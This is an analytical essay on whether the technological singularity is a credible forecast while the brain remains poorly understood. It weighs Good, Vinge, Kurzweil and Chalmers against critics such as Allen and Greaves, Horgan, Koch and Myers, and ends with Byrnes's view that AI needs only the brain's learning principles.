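# Is the technological singularity a credible forecast while the brain is not understood?

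## What the singularity forecast claims and where the brain comes in

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence passes human intelligence and change becomes too fast for people to foresee or direct. Most forecasters expect it to result from an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines, which then design even better ones. The word goes back to the 1950s, when the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann in which technological change seemed to be speeding towards a singularity in human history. Mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and the heads of AI companies have since given it different meanings and very different dates.

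A long-standing objection to the forecast is that neuroscientists have no full theory of how brains solve problems such as recognising a face or picking out one voice in a crowded room. Human-level AI, meaning software that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do, would have to solve the same problems. Some scientists and technologists hold that nobody can build it until such a theory exists (the brain-theory requirement), and that a singularity therefore cannot be near. The strength of the objection depends on what the forecasters predict and on what would count as understanding a brain.

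### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a still better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the twentieth century ended, but nobody did.

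Good also stated a condition that is rarely quoted with the famous passage. He wrote that to design the machine, one must "understand more about the human brain or human thought or both", and he offered an initial theory of how groups of nerve cells might physically hold memory and meaning. So the originator of the intelligence explosion accepted a mild form of the brain-theory requirement, since his first "or" means that a good enough account of thought might suffice without covering nerve cells.

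In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, described a point at which "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He emphasized that people could not predict what would follow, and he argued this by analogy with evolution. Natural selection tries things out slowly in the world, while people try them out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds better and quicker than ours would open a similar gap, and we could not work out what would happen after they arrived. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a range he based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity and expected only a glut of technical riches without it.

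The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He bases his forecast on trends, arguing that each generation of technology helps people build the next, so computing power and much else grow exponentially. He forecast human-level AI for 2029 and the singularity for 2045, and kept both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He also expects people to merge with their machines.

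Good, Vinge and Kurzweil make different predictions. Good describes a process in which machines design their successors, Vinge describes a limit on foresight, and Kurzweil extrapolates trends to a specific date, 2045. Those trends could continue until then without any machine designing its successor. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2007 that Kurzweil's smooth extrapolation is also hard to reconcile with the other two predictions, because Good expected a sudden upswing and Vinge thought nobody could extrapolate past the event.

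### The claim in the present tense

In 2026 several people who run AI companies began to describe the singularity as already under way. On 19 May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, closed Google's developer conference by saying that humanity stood at "the foothills of the singularity". In an interview for Semafor's *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’*, he said he takes the word to mean "the era that we're in", and he pointed to AI agents that were starting to work and to faster progress in parts of science and mathematics. According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Elon Musk announced on X that the singularity had arrived, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said much the same a few weeks later. Altman said in a podcast released on 25 July, "We're now, like, in the singularity." ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity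 has arrived* (2026) interprets this to mean that AI can now improve itself, but the remarks it quotes contain no definition.

In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a regular critic of the AI industry, complained that, so far as he knew, none of these executives had defined the term. He then tried several definitions and found that none had been met. People can still switch the machines off, so technology has not escaped control. Nobody has merged with AI through a brain implant, which is how Kurzweil described the singularity to *TIME*. To test whether AI met Good's standard, Marcus used ten feats from a bet he had made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and by his count current AI could manage no more than two.

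The complaint is fair when applied to Altman's podcast remark. Hassabis had offered a gloss, but it could hardly be false, since people are always in their own era. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave a usable definition in the autumn. In a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok, printed in full in Clark (2026), *Import AI 477*, he quoted Vinge and declared that the singularity had begun. A few issues later, in *Import AI 480*, he defined it as the period when science and technology advance faster than people can make sense of the results. His example was the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a question open since 2008 about when quantum computers can be exponentially faster than ordinary ones. A research system at the startup Physical Superintelligence, running an unreleased Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on its third day of work, and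 the proof-checking program Lean accepted it.

Clark's definition is testable, and Marcus made his count before this proof appeared. But the definition is weaker than Good's or Vinge's. Results could pile up faster than scientists can digest them while machines remain worse than people at many things and people still direct the design of each new model. We may therefore be in the singularity by Clark's definition but not by Good's. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, quoted in The Week, adds that the crossing might be hard to notice from the inside, much as a person falling into a black hole feels nothing special at the point of no return.

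### Three steps, and the one that the brain objection attacks

The philosopher David Chalmers gave the forecast its most careful form. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes AI at least as intelligent as an average person, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and AI as far beyond that person as the person is beyond a mouse. His argument then has three premises:

1. There will be human-level AI before long, which he takes to mean within centuries.
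2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI beyond it, where "soon" means within decades.
3. If there is AI beyond the human level, there will soon be AI far beyond it.

Each premise assumes that nothing, such as a nuclear war or a deliberate ban, stops people or machines from using their abilities. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether a machine is conscious. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong.

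The second premise depends on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, a way of making intelligent systems that its users can easily improve. If a learning program produces human-level AI, then a better learning program, or a longer run of the same one, should produce something more intelligent. The third premise depends on a proportionality thesis, which holds that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its maker, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1 to the power *n* times the starting level, and it passes a hundred times that level in about 48 generations. Chalmers also raises the possibility that the gains halve each generation, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on. Intelligence would then level off about 21 per cent above where it began, without an explosion.

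In a separate argument about speed, Yudkowsky proposed in 1996 that if computers double in speed every two years of work, and computers do the work, the doublings take two years, then one, then six months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Physics rules out infinite speed, but Chalmers replies that human brains are probably nowhere near the physical limits, so speeds could rise far above the brain's before reaching them.

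An argument based on our ignorance of the brain challenges the first premise, not the proportionality thesis. Chalmers himself saw the difficulty in that premise. He wrote in 2010 that the main bottleneck is software rather than hardware, because researchers have to find the right algorithms and "no one has come close to finding them ...". He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, the best-known advocates of the view that a theory of the brain is required, start from the same gap in software but reach a much more pessimistic conclusion.

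Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster. Evolution also produced intelligence without a theory of the brain, so such a theory cannot be necessary in principle. Chalmers concedes, however, that evolution may have needed a vast history or extraordinary luck. A process that works in principle could therefore still be hopeless as a research plan.

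Whether building a machine with human-level intelligence requires understanding the brain first depends on the method. Chalmers lists four methods: writing the program by hand, machine learning (adjusting a program's numbers to fit data or earn reward), artificial evolution, and simulating a brain neuron by neuron. The requirement is most plausible for the first, since a programmer who writes the rules has to know them, and this is the only method Chalmers thought unlikely to succeed. Brain simulation postpones the problem. Copying a brain more exactly does not make the copy more intelligent, so it is not obvious that improving the method would lead to greater intelligence. Someone would have to run the copies faster, alter them in useful ways, or learn enough from them to build something else.

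Forecasters also use the brain to estimate how powerful computers would need to be. Vinge describes a 1992 workshop at which most participants expected computers to match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single nerve cells compute far more than most people believed. If they were right, the machines of the day might fall short by a factor of ten billion, and Vinge allowed that the singularity might then never happen. Settling that dispute requires measuring how much brains can compute, but it doesn't require a theory of how they think.

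Forecasts of mind uploading, the transfer of a particular person's mind to a computer, depend on the brain in a different way. A company could build human-level AI without studying brains if some other method works, but uploading a person requires finding out which features of that person's brain matter and recording them. Kurzweil also expects implants to merge people with machines, and these must exchange signals with living nerve tissue. Capable AI might speed up research on the brain, but the facts would still have to be discovered. Uploading could therefore prove impossible even if an intelligence explosion happened.

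### What it would mean to understand a brain

A human brain contains roughly 86 billion nerve cells, or neurons. When the combined effect of signals from other cells crosses a threshold, a neuron fires a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second and travels along its output fibre. At the end of the fibre, the pulse reaches synapses, the junctions with other cells, where it usually releases a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses differ in strength and change with experience. The neural code is the set of rules by which this activity represents things in the world or in thought. For example, a touch receptor in the skin fires faster as the pressure on it grows, so its firing rate represents the pressure. Nobody can yet state such a clear rule for most of what people see, think and remember.

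When people argue about whether scientists "understand" the brain, they may mean that someone can predict its activity, explain how it solves a problem, or build something that solves the same problem. The neuroscientist David Marr supplied the vocabulary for distinguishing these meanings in *Vision* (1982). He argued that a system that processes information needs to be described at three levels: the problem (what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute), the procedure (how it represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other), and the physical machinery that carries out those steps. For example, a child and a shop till may add by the same procedure, working from right to left and carrying, on completely different machinery.

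Depth vision shows how the levels work in perception. The two eyes receive slightly different images, and the visual system must find which points in them match, because the offset between matching points gives the distance. Many possible matches are false, and to reject them the system must use facts about the world: a mark on a surface is in only one place at a time, and surfaces are mostly smooth. In 1976 Marr and Tomaso Poggio turned these facts into a procedure in which each candidate match strengthens neighbours at a similar depth and weakens rivals on the same line of sight. Whether cells in the visual cortex do anything similar is a separate question, about the machinery.

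Depth vision illustrates the three kinds of understanding. A researcher could train a large network on recordings from those cells until it predicted their firing for any new pair of images, without knowing what problem the cells were solving or what steps they used. To explain depth vision, the researcher would have to state the problem and the procedure and show how the cells carry it out. An engineer building a robot that judges distance with two cameras needs only a procedure that works, which may differ from the brain's. If the robot learned the procedure from examples, the engineer may be unable to say what it is.

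In these terms, the brain-theory requirement is the claim that building an intelligent machine depends on explaining the brain. People who expect the brain's principles to emerge soon can accept that claim. Advocates of brain copying hope to reproduce the machinery so faithfully that the copy carries out the same procedure without anyone having to understand it. Advocates of machine learning specify the problem, through examples or rewards, and leave the computer to search for a procedure. Each camp can point to real progress in "understanding the brain" or in doing without it, but the kind of progress matters. A perfect predictor of nerve activity, for instance, would not meet the brain-theory requirement, because it could leave both the problem and the procedure unexplained.

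## The argument that a theory of the brain must come first

Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known version of this argument, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in *MIT Technology Review*, in October 2011. They were answering Kurzweil's forecast of a singularity in 2045. They allowed that one might happen eventually, but expected it to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015), a page from a research group that studies AI forecasts, breaks the article into steps. Slightly reworded, they are:

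1. Human-level AI needs new software as well as faster hardware.
2. There are three ways to get that software: work out a detailed scientific theory of the brain, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.
3. Neuroscientists will not have a detailed enough theory by 2045.
4. Nobody will duplicate a brain by 2045, because even a good scan leaves out how the parts behave.
5. Nobody will build an equivalent from scratch by 2045, because AI research is far from that goal and is not speeding up.

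If all five are true, there will be no human-level AI by 2045, and so no singularity of the kind Kurzweil predicts.

### Which premise carries the weight

The premise about hardware is easy to accept. In 2009 a team at IBM simulated a billion simplified neurons and ten trillion synapses, at least as many as a cat has. But the simulation could not smell food or tell day from night, as the Cambridge biologist Dennis Bray pointed out in a chapter for Eden, Moor and colleagues' 2012 essay collection, *Singularity Hypotheses*. The team had a big enough computer but did not know how to connect the neurons to do anything useful.

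Allen and Greaves's argument as a whole treats a theory of the brain as one of three routes to the software, and it concludes only that every route is slow. Some of their sentences make the stricter claim that such a theory must come first. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, reprints one saying that advanced software "requires a prior scientific understanding of the foundations of human cognition". *Existential risk from AI*, an online set of notes on such arguments, includes another like it. In *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011), the transhumanist writer Lincoln Cannon answered the stricter claim by arguing that a singularity needs no understanding at all, because people can scan and simulate systems they do not understand.

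Allen and Greaves discussed AI built from scratch, which they would have had no reason to do if they had held the strict view that a theory of the brain must come first. Understanding cognition also need not mean understanding neurons, as Good had allowed. For example, a computer scientist could work out an effective procedure for recognising faces without looking at a neuron.

The argument depends most on its premise about building from scratch. Even if neuroscientists have no theory of the brain by 2045 and nobody has copied a brain, engineers could still produce human-level AI by finding the programs some other way. To rule this out, Allen and Greaves described how brittle AI was in 2011. A program that played excellent chess could not play any other game, and a medical program full of facts about the body could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. These examples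 are fair, but they describe AI at one date and give little idea of how fast it would improve over the next thirty-four years. AI Impacts made a similar complaint about the whole article, which contains no comparable measures of progress in AI or brain science. A reader therefore cannot tell whether "slow" means too slow for 2045, and people with at least as much expertise disagreed with Allen and Greaves.

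Allen and Greaves also cannot conclude that human-level AI is unlikely merely because each of the three routes to it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose each route had a one-in-five chance of success by 2045. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one route succeeded would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 per cent. Allen and Greaves would need to show either that each route's chance is very small or that all the routes share an obstacle.

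### The complexity brake

Their shared obstacle is the complexity brake: each advance in understanding a complex natural system makes the next one harder. Researchers need more and more specialised knowledge, and their theories need more and more parts. Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer, which repeats a few kinds of component billions of times. Evolution and experience, they argue, have shaped every circuit in the brain separately, so the closer scientists look, the more variation they find. (Kurzweil replied that the genome is far too small to specify every circuit separately.)

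The brake slows efforts to copy the brain because a copy needs a good model of each part. Allen and Greaves compared this to simulating a bird's flight, for which a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough without knowing how everything works together. It is less clear why the brake should slow AI built from scratch. When programmers write every rule by hand, the rules interfere with each other as they multiply, but the brain's complexity does not tell us whether a learning program would have the same problem.

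The economist Arnold Kling, who quotes the passage in *The Complexity Brake*, thought the same thing happened in cancer research and macroeconomics. One of Kling's readers objected that the world was hopelessly complex until Newton simplified it. Another answered that Newton had revealed complexity nobody knew was there. Both have a point, because Newton's laws raised questions that took physicists centuries to answer, but engineers could meanwhile use them to predict the paths of shells and planets. A field can therefore have a growing list of unsolved problems and still produce a theory good enough to build with.

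In *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"* (2015), Gerald Loeb, a biomedical engineer at the University of Southern California, compares brain science with astronomy. While engineers moved from propeller planes to rockets, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than anyone had thought, so the goal of colonising it moved away faster than rockets improved. Likewise, chip designers are close to packing as many transistors onto silicon as the brain has neurons, but neuroscientists have learned that one neuron does far more than one transistor.

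The comparison is a good argument against estimating a brain's computing power by counting its neurons, and it also applies to anyone who wants an exact copy of a brain. But discoveries about neurons do not make it harder to match what people can do, such as translating a letter or diagnosing a disease, just as the discovery of distant galaxies did not move the Moon further away. Loeb accepts part of this, since he expects large networks of crude, 1950s-style artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete.

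In a 2011 essay arguing against Kurzweil, "The Singularity Is Far", the Johns Hopkins neuroscientist David Linden granted that data about the brain were growing exponentially but argued that understanding was growing only linearly. If neuroscientists had 1 per cent of the theory they needed, adding one percentage point a year would take them another 99 years, while doubling their understanding every two years would take a little over 13. Kurzweil's trends, such as the falling cost of DNA sequencing and the sharper resolution of brain scans, are trends in data, and Linden is right that more data do not automatically bring more understanding. However, nobody has a unit for understanding, so "linear" is an experienced scientist's impression rather than a measurement. A linear forecast also leaves out the possibility of a sudden simplification like Newton's, which Allen and Greaves allowed for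 when they described science as slow work broken by unpredictable insights.

### The unsolved neural code

The science journalist John Horgan argued that the unsolved problem of the neural code stands in the way of the singularity. He first made the case in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 and revised it in 2016 for Scientific American's *The Singularity and the Neural Code*. Horgan uses "neural code" broadly, for the algorithms that turn spikes and other brain activity into perceptions, memories and intentions. In Marr's terms, this includes the brain's procedures as well as its representations.

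Horgan asked leading neuroscientists how close they were to understanding how brains make minds. Eric Kandel, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on memory, said "No one has the foggiest notion." Kandel had traced the chemical and genetic processes by which sea slugs form memories, so he knew how much a scientist can learn about the brain's machinery without understanding its procedures. Gerald Edelman, another Nobel laureate, proposed that large groups of neurons representing different memories compete, and that the group that best matches the incoming signal wins, which is how a person recognises an animal as a dog rather than a cat. The theory never caught on, and Horgan suggests that Edelman's impenetrable jargon may be the reason. Other researchers have proposed codes based on how often neurons fire, exactly when they fire, or how many fire together, but Horgan considers all of them seriously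 flawed.

Nearly all living things share one simple genetic code. Christof Koch, a neuroscientist who worked for years with Francis Crick, told Horgan he doubted the neural code would be "anything as simple and as universal". The sounds in a word change within a fraction of a second, while smells come and go much more slowly, so hearing and smell probably use different codes. Koch thought there might be no universal principle beyond the brain's ability to develop new codes as it needs them. If so, neuroscientists have many codes to find, and solving one might not help much with the next.

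Horgan's argument is strongest against the forecasts it was aimed at, uploading and brain implants. Moving a person's memories to a computer requires knowing how the brain stores them. The British neurobiologist Steven Rose illustrated this with an imaginary "cerebroscope" that records everything in his brain, at every scale, as he watches a red bus come down the street. He argued that nobody could read the recording without knowing his whole life, including the time in childhood when a bus nearly ran him over.

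None of this applies to a machine that has to recognise buses without replicating Steven Rose's mind. Horgan also accepts that computers may already have enough raw power. If the brain has a quadrillion synapses and each handles ten spikes a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second, a rate that some supercomputers had passed by 2016. He then cites Rose's view that spikes are only part of the brain's processing, a doubt that a minority also raised at Vinge's 1992 workshop. This doubt affects the hardware estimate, but it is not evidence that the software has to be based on the brain.

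Miguel Nicolelis of Duke University, a pioneer of brain implants, goes further than Horgan. He calls the singularity "a bunch of hot air" and holds that no engineering can reproduce a brain, as quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The brain is not computable* (2013). If he is right, a brain can never be copied on a computer, whereas Allen and Greaves only expected copying one to take a long time. His claim does not rule out a machine that reaches the same results by other means.

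In his 2024 book *Toward Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*, the AI analyst Eitan Azoff argues that the way to human-level AI is to crack the neural code and then reproduce it in software. This is closer to a strict requirement for a theory of the brain than any of the routes Allen and Greaves list. The brain is the only system known to have human-level intelligence, so an engineer who understood its methods would know that they worked. This is a sensible reason to study the brain, but to show that engineers have to, Azoff would also need to explain why every other method must fail.

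### Koch's ten million years

*Modular Biological Complexity* (Koch, 2012) responded to predictions that computers would fully simulate a human brain within a decade. Koch, who had recently become chief scientific officer of the brain institute that Allen founded, argued that living systems contain huge numbers of very different parts, and that scientists must probe "a large fraction" of the interactions among those parts to understand a system completely.

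Koch counted the possible interactions using the Bell number, which is the number of ways to divide *n* things into groups. Three parts can be grouped in five ways, because they can all be together, all be separate, or form a pair and a single in three ways. Four parts can be grouped in 15 ways, ten in 115,975, and a hundred in about 10¹¹⁵, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

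Koch applied this to the visual cortex. In Scientific American's *Modular complexity, and reverse engineering the brain*, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar reports that Koch estimated about ten million years for two million neurons, assuming that technology keeps improving at the pace of Moore's law. A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. The Bell number for two million has more than nine million digits, so computers would have to double in speed about 32 million times to bring a task of that size within reach. At one doubling every year or two, this would take tens of millions of years. The calculation is a good answer to forecasts like Kurzweil's because the Bell number grows faster than any exponential, so even if computing power kept doubling forever, it would not catch up in any useful time.

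But scientists do not need to examine every grouping to develop a theory. The Bell number counts the ways of dividing up the entire set, and testing each possible combination of parts once would involve far fewer cases. Ten parts have 1,023 combinations, counting single parts, compared with 115,975 groupings. Most pairs of neurons also have no direct connection. Two million neurons form about two trillion pairs, but if each neuron received signals from 5,000 others, there would be ten billion connections, which a computer can store.

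Theories also work by leaving things out. For example, Marr and Poggio used facts about surfaces to rule out nearly all the possible matches between two images, so nobody had to test every set of matches. Koch points out that physicists can treat a gas statistically because its molecules are identical, and he is right that differences between neurons make averaging risky. But his figure of ten million years estimates how long an exhaustive search would take. It is a lower limit on the time to a theory only if a theory requires such a search, and people understand modern computer chips without one.

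Koch himself proposes simplifying the problem by looking for modules, groups of parts that interact mostly with each other. Twelve parts can be grouped in 4,213,597 ways. If they form three modules of four, there are 15 groupings inside each module and 5 ways to group the modules, or 50 cases in all. Engineers design chips this way so they can connect blocks without thinking about every transistor inside.

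Whether the brain is built like that is an open question. Jogalekar thinks it probably has modules but warns that nobody knows how to draw their boundaries, which might shift from moment to moment. *Three Controversial Hypotheses Concerning Computation in the Primate Cortex* (Dean, Corrado and Shlens, 2012) includes among its hypotheses the idea that the mind consists of relatively independent units. If the brain is strongly modular, Koch's huge number is irrelevant. If it is not, a complete theory may be out of reach, which strengthens the case for a partial theory or for doing without a theory.

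### Turing's wager

Alan Turing made a related point about computer programs in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). He reported that he had put a small program on the Manchester computer that replied to a sixteen-digit number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to an untried number, and suggested that a thousand years of watching would not be enough.

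Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing’s wager*, apply this to neuroscience. An investigator might have to test more candidate programs than there are atoms in the observable universe to find the one in the Manchester machine, and the brain has tens of thousands of inputs and processes them in far more complicated ways. They accept that modern scientists have two advantages: measuring activity inside the brain rules out many candidates, and supercomputers can test thousands of candidates a second. But somebody still has to propose equations worth testing. They note that the most popular searches in the Kymata Atlas, Cambridge University's database of equations for brain processes, include "morality", "consciousness" and "ego", for which nobody has an equation. They advise neuroscientists to work on particular medical or technical problems, or to look for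 basic principles that would narrow the search.

This is good advice for people who want a complete mathematical description of the brain, but Turing was answering critics who said that people cannot be machines because they do not follow fixed rules. He replied that failing to find such rules does not prove there are none. Later in the same paper, he proposed building an intelligent machine by writing a program like a child's mind and teaching it, which does not require anyone to work out the adult brain's program first.

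The wager is about finding the one program that a particular machine is running, but an engineer only needs a program that does the job, and there may be many. In Eden and colleagues' collection, the neuroscientist Randal Koene, an advocate of brain copying, imagines fifty programs that control the temperature in a dishwasher, each written differently. Someone who studies them and writes a new one that also works has produced a fifty-first program, not a copy of any of the fifty. Koene meant this as a warning that a simulation can behave correctly without being faithful to a particular brain, but the fifty-first program is good enough for an engineer who only needs the dishwasher to work.

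### Matching performance and matching mechanism

In *Brain vs. Machine*, a 2011 statement for the same project, Bray based his case on the distinction between two questions, how well machines can do what people do and how closely their workings resemble the brain's. He was optimistic about the first, and thought machines could be capable of "reproducing human performance in any specified intellectual task within a decade", with sentience as the outstanding exception. But he thought scientists were "still in the dark ages" on the second question.

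Bray kept both answers in the published chapter. He wrote that most software engineers neither know nor care about anatomy, and that programs for playing chess or flying planes solve their problems in ways rarely found in biology. Even artificial neural networks, which began as a simple model of nerve cells, became less like the brain as they became more useful. He named human-level vision and ordinary conversation as problems that machines had not yet solved, but he thought it rash to call any particular ability permanently out of reach.

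Bray's doubts about sensory coding concern models of the brain. In the rodent olfactory bulb, the first part of the brain to process smells, about 40,000 receptor neurons of the same type feed into each cluster of connections. The bulb first represents an odour through the set of cells that are active, but the timing of their activity may matter more at later stages, and a modeller would have to wire the two schemes very differently. Bray also describes a 2011 experiment in which researchers watched individual synapses in the auditory cortex of living mice. Synapses on a single neuron responded to different tones in no obvious order, and their activity did not always make the neuron fire. Bray concludes that a model of such a region can be no more accurate than scientists' understanding of its physiology. Koene replied that this confuses understanding a brain's overall strategy with recording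 enough data to replicate it. Neither argued that a machine must use the mouse's code to hear.

Bray is less confident about machines that do everything at once. He ends the chapter wondering whether flexible behaviour in the real world, and the ability to do many things together, might require hardware more like living cells and a method of development more like natural selection. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast of success within a decade, unless the word "specified" limits that forecast to tasks described in advance. Matching people at any one such task is easier than building a single system that copes with whatever comes up, and human-level AI is closer to the second. If Bray is right about what is missing, engineers would have to borrow more from biology than they usually do, but they would not necessarily need a theory of the brain.

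## The argument that the brain's main principles can be found soon

Allen and Greaves expected a theory of the brain to take a very long time because they thought evolution had shaped every circuit separately. Kurzweil (2011) rejected this premise in *Kurzweil responds*, published a week after their article. He agreed that human-level AI needs better software and that the brain is a good place to look for it. But he argued that the brain consists largely of a few designs repeated many times, and that scientists therefore have far fewer things to explain than its number of neurons suggests.

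Kurzweil had given his main examples a year earlier, in a passage that *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, by the biologist P. Z. Myers, reprints and disputes. He said that the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, repeats one module of four types of neuron about ten billion times. That figure looks far too high, since the cerebellum has only about 15 million of its main output neurons, but the repetition is real. He said that the cortex, the folded outer layer that handles much of perception and thought, repeats a more complicated pattern-recognising module about a billion times. In his account, the copies become different by learning from different signals, and AI systems learn this way too. IBM's program Watson won the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011 using knowledge it had drawn from some 200 million pages of text, not knowledge that IBM staff had typed in.

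Kurzweil's plan is to study the brain one region at a time. In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), an essay for the website Edge, he wrote that the brain has hundreds of regions that use different methods. He argued that engineers can replace a whole cluster of neurons with an algorithm that does the same job, often with much less computing, rather than imitate each neuron. He cited the engineers Carver Mead and Lloyd Watts. Watts modelled the early stages of hearing, and his company later sold chips based on that work to suppress background noise in mobile phones. This is a success for the plan, although the early stages of hearing are much easier to study than memory or reasoning.

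### What the size of the genome shows

Kurzweil also used the size of the genome to argue that Allen and Greaves must be wrong about separately designed circuits. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, the letters of DNA. Each has four possible values and so carries two bits, for a total of six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounded to 800 million. Because long stretches of DNA repeat, he estimated that the genome would compress to about 50 million bytes without losing anything, and that roughly half of that concerns the brain. In 2001 he had remarked that the compressed genome was smaller than Microsoft Word, putting it at only 23 million bytes.

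A list of the brain's connections would be much longer than the genome. Identifying one neuron among 86 billion takes 37 bits. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses, so listing the target of each would take 3,700 trillion bits, or about 460 trillion bytes. That is more than half a million times the size of the raw genome and about nine million times the size of Kurzweil's compressed version. If each target were chosen from only the 10,000 nearest neurons, each synapse would take 14 bits, and the list would still take 175 trillion bytes.

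The genome therefore cannot hold a wiring diagram, but it can hold rules for growing the wiring: which types of cell to make, roughly where their fibres should go, and how synapses should change with use. Kurzweil concluded that engineers need only find these rules and can then let a machine learn the rest. A design of 50 million bytes is not simple, but software companies routinely handle bigger ones.

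Myers, who studies how animals develop, had attacked the argument in August 2010 after Kurzweil spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. He objected that the genome only starts a process. Proteins and cells then interact, and each stage adds information that was not in the DNA, so the genome's size does not limit the complexity of the brain. Myers compares the argument to counting the transistors in an Intel processor and concluding that operating systems and computer games must be simple, when even a perfect copy of the processor would not include the games.

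Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to work out the brain's design by reading DNA. He had claimed that the genome limits how much information the brain can contain before it interacts with its environment. *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, a 2010 post on Skepticblog that sides mostly with Myers, replies that no brain exists before such interaction. For example, the visual cortex needs visual stimulation to organise itself, and binocular vision develops only if both eyes can see.

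These objections weaken the calculation but do not refute it. Brain development depends on chance, experience and the chemistry of the cell as well as DNA. Chance adds information but not design, since people whose brains differ in countless random details can all see and talk. Experience adds a great deal, such as a child's knowledge of English, but a machine can have experience too. The chemistry is a bigger problem for Kurzweil. DNA works as a set of instructions only inside a cell, where physics makes proteins fold and stick together. An engineer running the same instructions on a computer would have to supply that physics, which the 50 million bytes do not include. Engineers could avoid the problem by finding the brain's learning rules directly. In that case, the genome's small size is a good reason to expect the rules to be manageable, but it no longer sets a strict upper limit on them.

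Myers also complained that Kurzweil never said how much scientists already knew about the brain or how much they needed to know. Without both amounts, an exponential trend cannot be used to predict a date. A penny in a savings account grows exponentially, but it will not become a million dollars in twenty years. The size of the genome does not help predict the date, because it concerns the length of a description of the brain's main principles and not the time people will need to find them.

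### Short answers that take a long time to find

There are 2 to the power 400 million possible files of 50 million bytes, a number with about 120 million digits, so nobody will find the brain's program by trying them all. Researchers need insight, which can be slow to come even for very short programs. The busy beaver problem, a puzzle from 1962, is to find how long very simple computers can run before they stop. Mathematicians did not solve it for machines with only five internal states and two rules per state until 2024.

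Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has made the most developed recent case that the brain's principles are within reach, but he accepts that good ideas can be simple in hindsight and still arrive late. Byrnes (2025) made this point in *Foom & Doom 1*, in reply to people who say that somebody would already have found a much better approach to AI if one existed. He gave the example of wheels on suitcases. He also suggested that the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859 that was still unproved when he wrote, might have a proof that is not especially intricate.

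The reply is sound, but while it supports the claim that the brain's main principles are simple, it equally weakens the claim that they will be found soon. If thousands of capable people can miss a simple principle for decades, its simplicity is no reason to expect them to find it in the next decade rather than the one after.

### Byrnes on what engineers need to understand

Byrnes's main contribution is to separate two jobs that people often run together. Byrnes, in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, an essay from around 2020, argues that neuroscientists may never explain everything the brain does at the level of its machinery, and that engineers do not need them to. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, another name for human-level AI.)

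Byrnes's best example is a cluster of about thirty neurons that controls a lobster's stomach. Neuroscientists have had its complete wiring diagram for decades and have recorded from its cells and modelled them at length, yet they still cannot fully explain how it works. The same neuron can behave differently in different lobsters. But the cluster produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer can write in a single line of code. Byrnes compares this with a 1996 experiment in which the engineer Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary process to design a circuit of 37 logic gates. The circuit worked, apparently by exploiting electrical quirks of the particular chip, since it ran differently on supposedly identical chips. Nothing required biological evolution to keep neurons tidy either, so Byrnes expects brains to be full of such tricks.

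In Marr's terms, Byrnes is saying that engineers need to understand the problem and a workable procedure for solving it, but not most of the machinery. He applies this above all to the cortex, which he thinks is a learning system with roughly the same design throughout. In his view, it starts out knowing almost nothing, builds a model that predicts its inputs, and uses the model to choose actions that bring reward. If a circuit helps with that task, a person should be able to understand why and write a program that does the same. Engineers would not need to copy the facts and skills an adult cortex has learned, because a machine with the right learning rules could learn its own. Byrnes even expects the principles of human intelligence to be easier to find than a complete account of a worm with a hundred neurons. Researchers know what they are trying to explain about human intelligence, whereas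 any detail of the worm might be an accident or might help it survive something that happens once in five generations.

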